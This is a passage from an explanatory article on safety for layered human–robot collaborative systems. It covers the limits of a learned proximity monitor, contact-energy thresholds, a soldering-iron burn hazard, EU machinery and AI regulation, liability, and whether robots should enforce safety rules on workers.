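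The researchers trained the network on simulated moving boxes, which stood in for people, and on about seven minutes of real recordings with nobody present. The thinnest boxes were 3 cm across, so a single finger is thinner than anything the network learned to detect. The inner zone consists of 8,910 cubes, and the arms stop only when there are obstacles in at least nine of them. A hand takes up roughly that much space, so the arms might not stop until part of the forearm is also inside the zone.

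Kim and colleagues have therefore put a learned model in the layer that most needs verification. They did this because a simple distance rule caused too many false alarms in the cluttered cell. The arrangement is sensible if the monitor only reduces how often people and robot arms get close, and if the speed limits and collision detection underneath can prevent injury on their own.

The researchers checked this by calculating the arms' kinetic energy at the reduced speed. The highest value was 0.295 joules, which is below the limits for the hand (0.49) and chest (1.6) but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11). They considered contact with the head unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down to look at a solder joint could easily put their face there. Slowing the arms to 43% of normal speed instead of 70% would bring the energy within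 the limit for the face.

### What the lower layers can't detect

The energy calculation covers only blunt contact with a body part that is free to move, yet one of the two arms holds a soldering iron. The monitor represents a tool as a plain box, so it treats a rubber gripper and hot metal the same way. A protective stop doesn't remove the risk of burns, because the iron is just as hot when the arm is still.

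The pump bench would have the same gap, because the filter would allow the handover of a housing at 80°C if the arm moved slowly enough. Only the planner could prevent it, with no certified layer as a backup. For such hazards, a layered robot is no more reliable than its planner unless someone adds a specific measure, such as a temperature sensor or a cover for the soldering iron. The risk assessment should therefore list these hazards separately and state which layer handles each one.

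Some checks of this kind can wait a few seconds. After the factory run, Kim and colleagues added a VLM that checks a photograph of the motors for foreign objects or upside-down motors. The robot takes the picture while waiting to unload a finished motor, so the check doesn't slow production. The VLM was right in 98.3% of 60 trials. This check protects the product, but before the next cycle a planner could use the same method to look for a missing cover or a blade on the bench.

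### Who has to approve a learned safety function

From 20 January 2027, robots sold in the EU must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. According to EU-OSHA, manufacturers must design machines to meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, document how they did so and carry out a conformity assessment.

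Some of the regulation's requirements suit a layered design. The control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and the machine must allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded. The regulation also requires designers to consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine can cause.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body must assess six high-risk categories. One category, described in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in, although the outside body then assesses only those systems. A planner that only proposes tasks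 would probably not need outside approval, but a learned monitor that stops the arm might.

It is unclear how many learned monitors this includes, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after installation or also those that learn only beforehand. Most machine-learning systems in use learn only beforehand, as does Kim and colleagues' monitor.

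The broad reading protects workers better. The gaps in that monitor come from its training data, so they are present from the first day, and an outside assessor would be useful for this kind of weakness. The narrow reading does have some support, since a model that no longer changes will behave the same way after its approval as before it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied as well. It classed AI safety components in machinery as high-risk and imposed duties on matters such as data quality. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed this. The Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays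 key deadlines, introduces new rules* adds that most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to such products.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these additions should apply by 2 August 2028. They include duties to monitor products after sale and to report serious incidents. If manufacturers also had to record operating hours, this could supply some of the missing evidence on failure rates.

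Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that supporters of the change argued that machinery was already heavily regulated and that a second set of rules would duplicate work and costs. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the AI Act's duties were designed specifically for AI, and that workers can die if an AI safety component fails. It also warns of a gap in protection until 2028.

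Moving machinery out of the AI Act is not the main cause of the gap. The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products to August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait anyway. It matters more whether the Commission finishes on time and keeps the requirements as strict as the originals.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) explains that AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance no longer automatically count as high-risk if their failure doesn't endanger anyone. If the new machinery rules take the same approach, the manufacturer of a layered robot could argue that a planning error is harmless because the filter would catch it. The filter would catch an error that would cause a collision, but not one involving a hot housing.

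Technical standards are less advanced than the law. In 2024, ISO and the IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety that covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine. But a technical report describes methods without setting requirements.

Until the machinery rules change, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. But Caroli notes that these standards were still unfinished in May 2026, shortly before the original deadline. An outside assessor therefore has no agreed test for how often a learned monitor may miss a hand. The layered design helps here because an assessor can approve the filter and the force limits by established methods, without relying on the planner for safety.

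### Responsibility, and robots that enforce rules

If a layered robot injures someone, several companies may be responsible. Google DeepMind tells customers that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using the models safely. At the pump bench, this would put most of the burden on the integrator who combined the model with the arm. Social Europe argues that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the systems. This is fair to workers, who can't inspect a neural network and usually have no say in which one their employer buys.

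An injured worker who sues the manufacturer normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult if the cause lies in a neural network's calculations. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Separate layers can also help if each keeps a log, because investigators could then see what the planner proposed, whether the filter allowed it and what the sensors detected.

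Some legal scholars have suggested that robots should also enforce safety rules on the people around them. A robot could refuse to start until the worker puts on gloves, or report someone who disables a light curtain. Supporters point out that a robot can watch all the time and react faster than a supervisor. The German surveys on disabled safeguards also suggest that human supervision is often lax.

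Machines already enforce some rules. A gate switch, for example, stops the robot when someone opens the gate. That rule is the same for everyone, and anyone can find out what triggers it. But a learned model may classify a worker as careless because they move differently after an injury, and it may be impossible to find out why. Reports about individuals also add to surveillance, and an employer could use them to blame a worker for an accident that a better guard would have prevented.

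A robot should therefore be allowed to restrict its own movements, for instance by keeping the screwdriver still while the worker's glove is off, as long as the worker can see the reason and call someone if the robot is wrong. Decisions about warnings, pay or dismissal should stay with a person who has to hear the worker's side.
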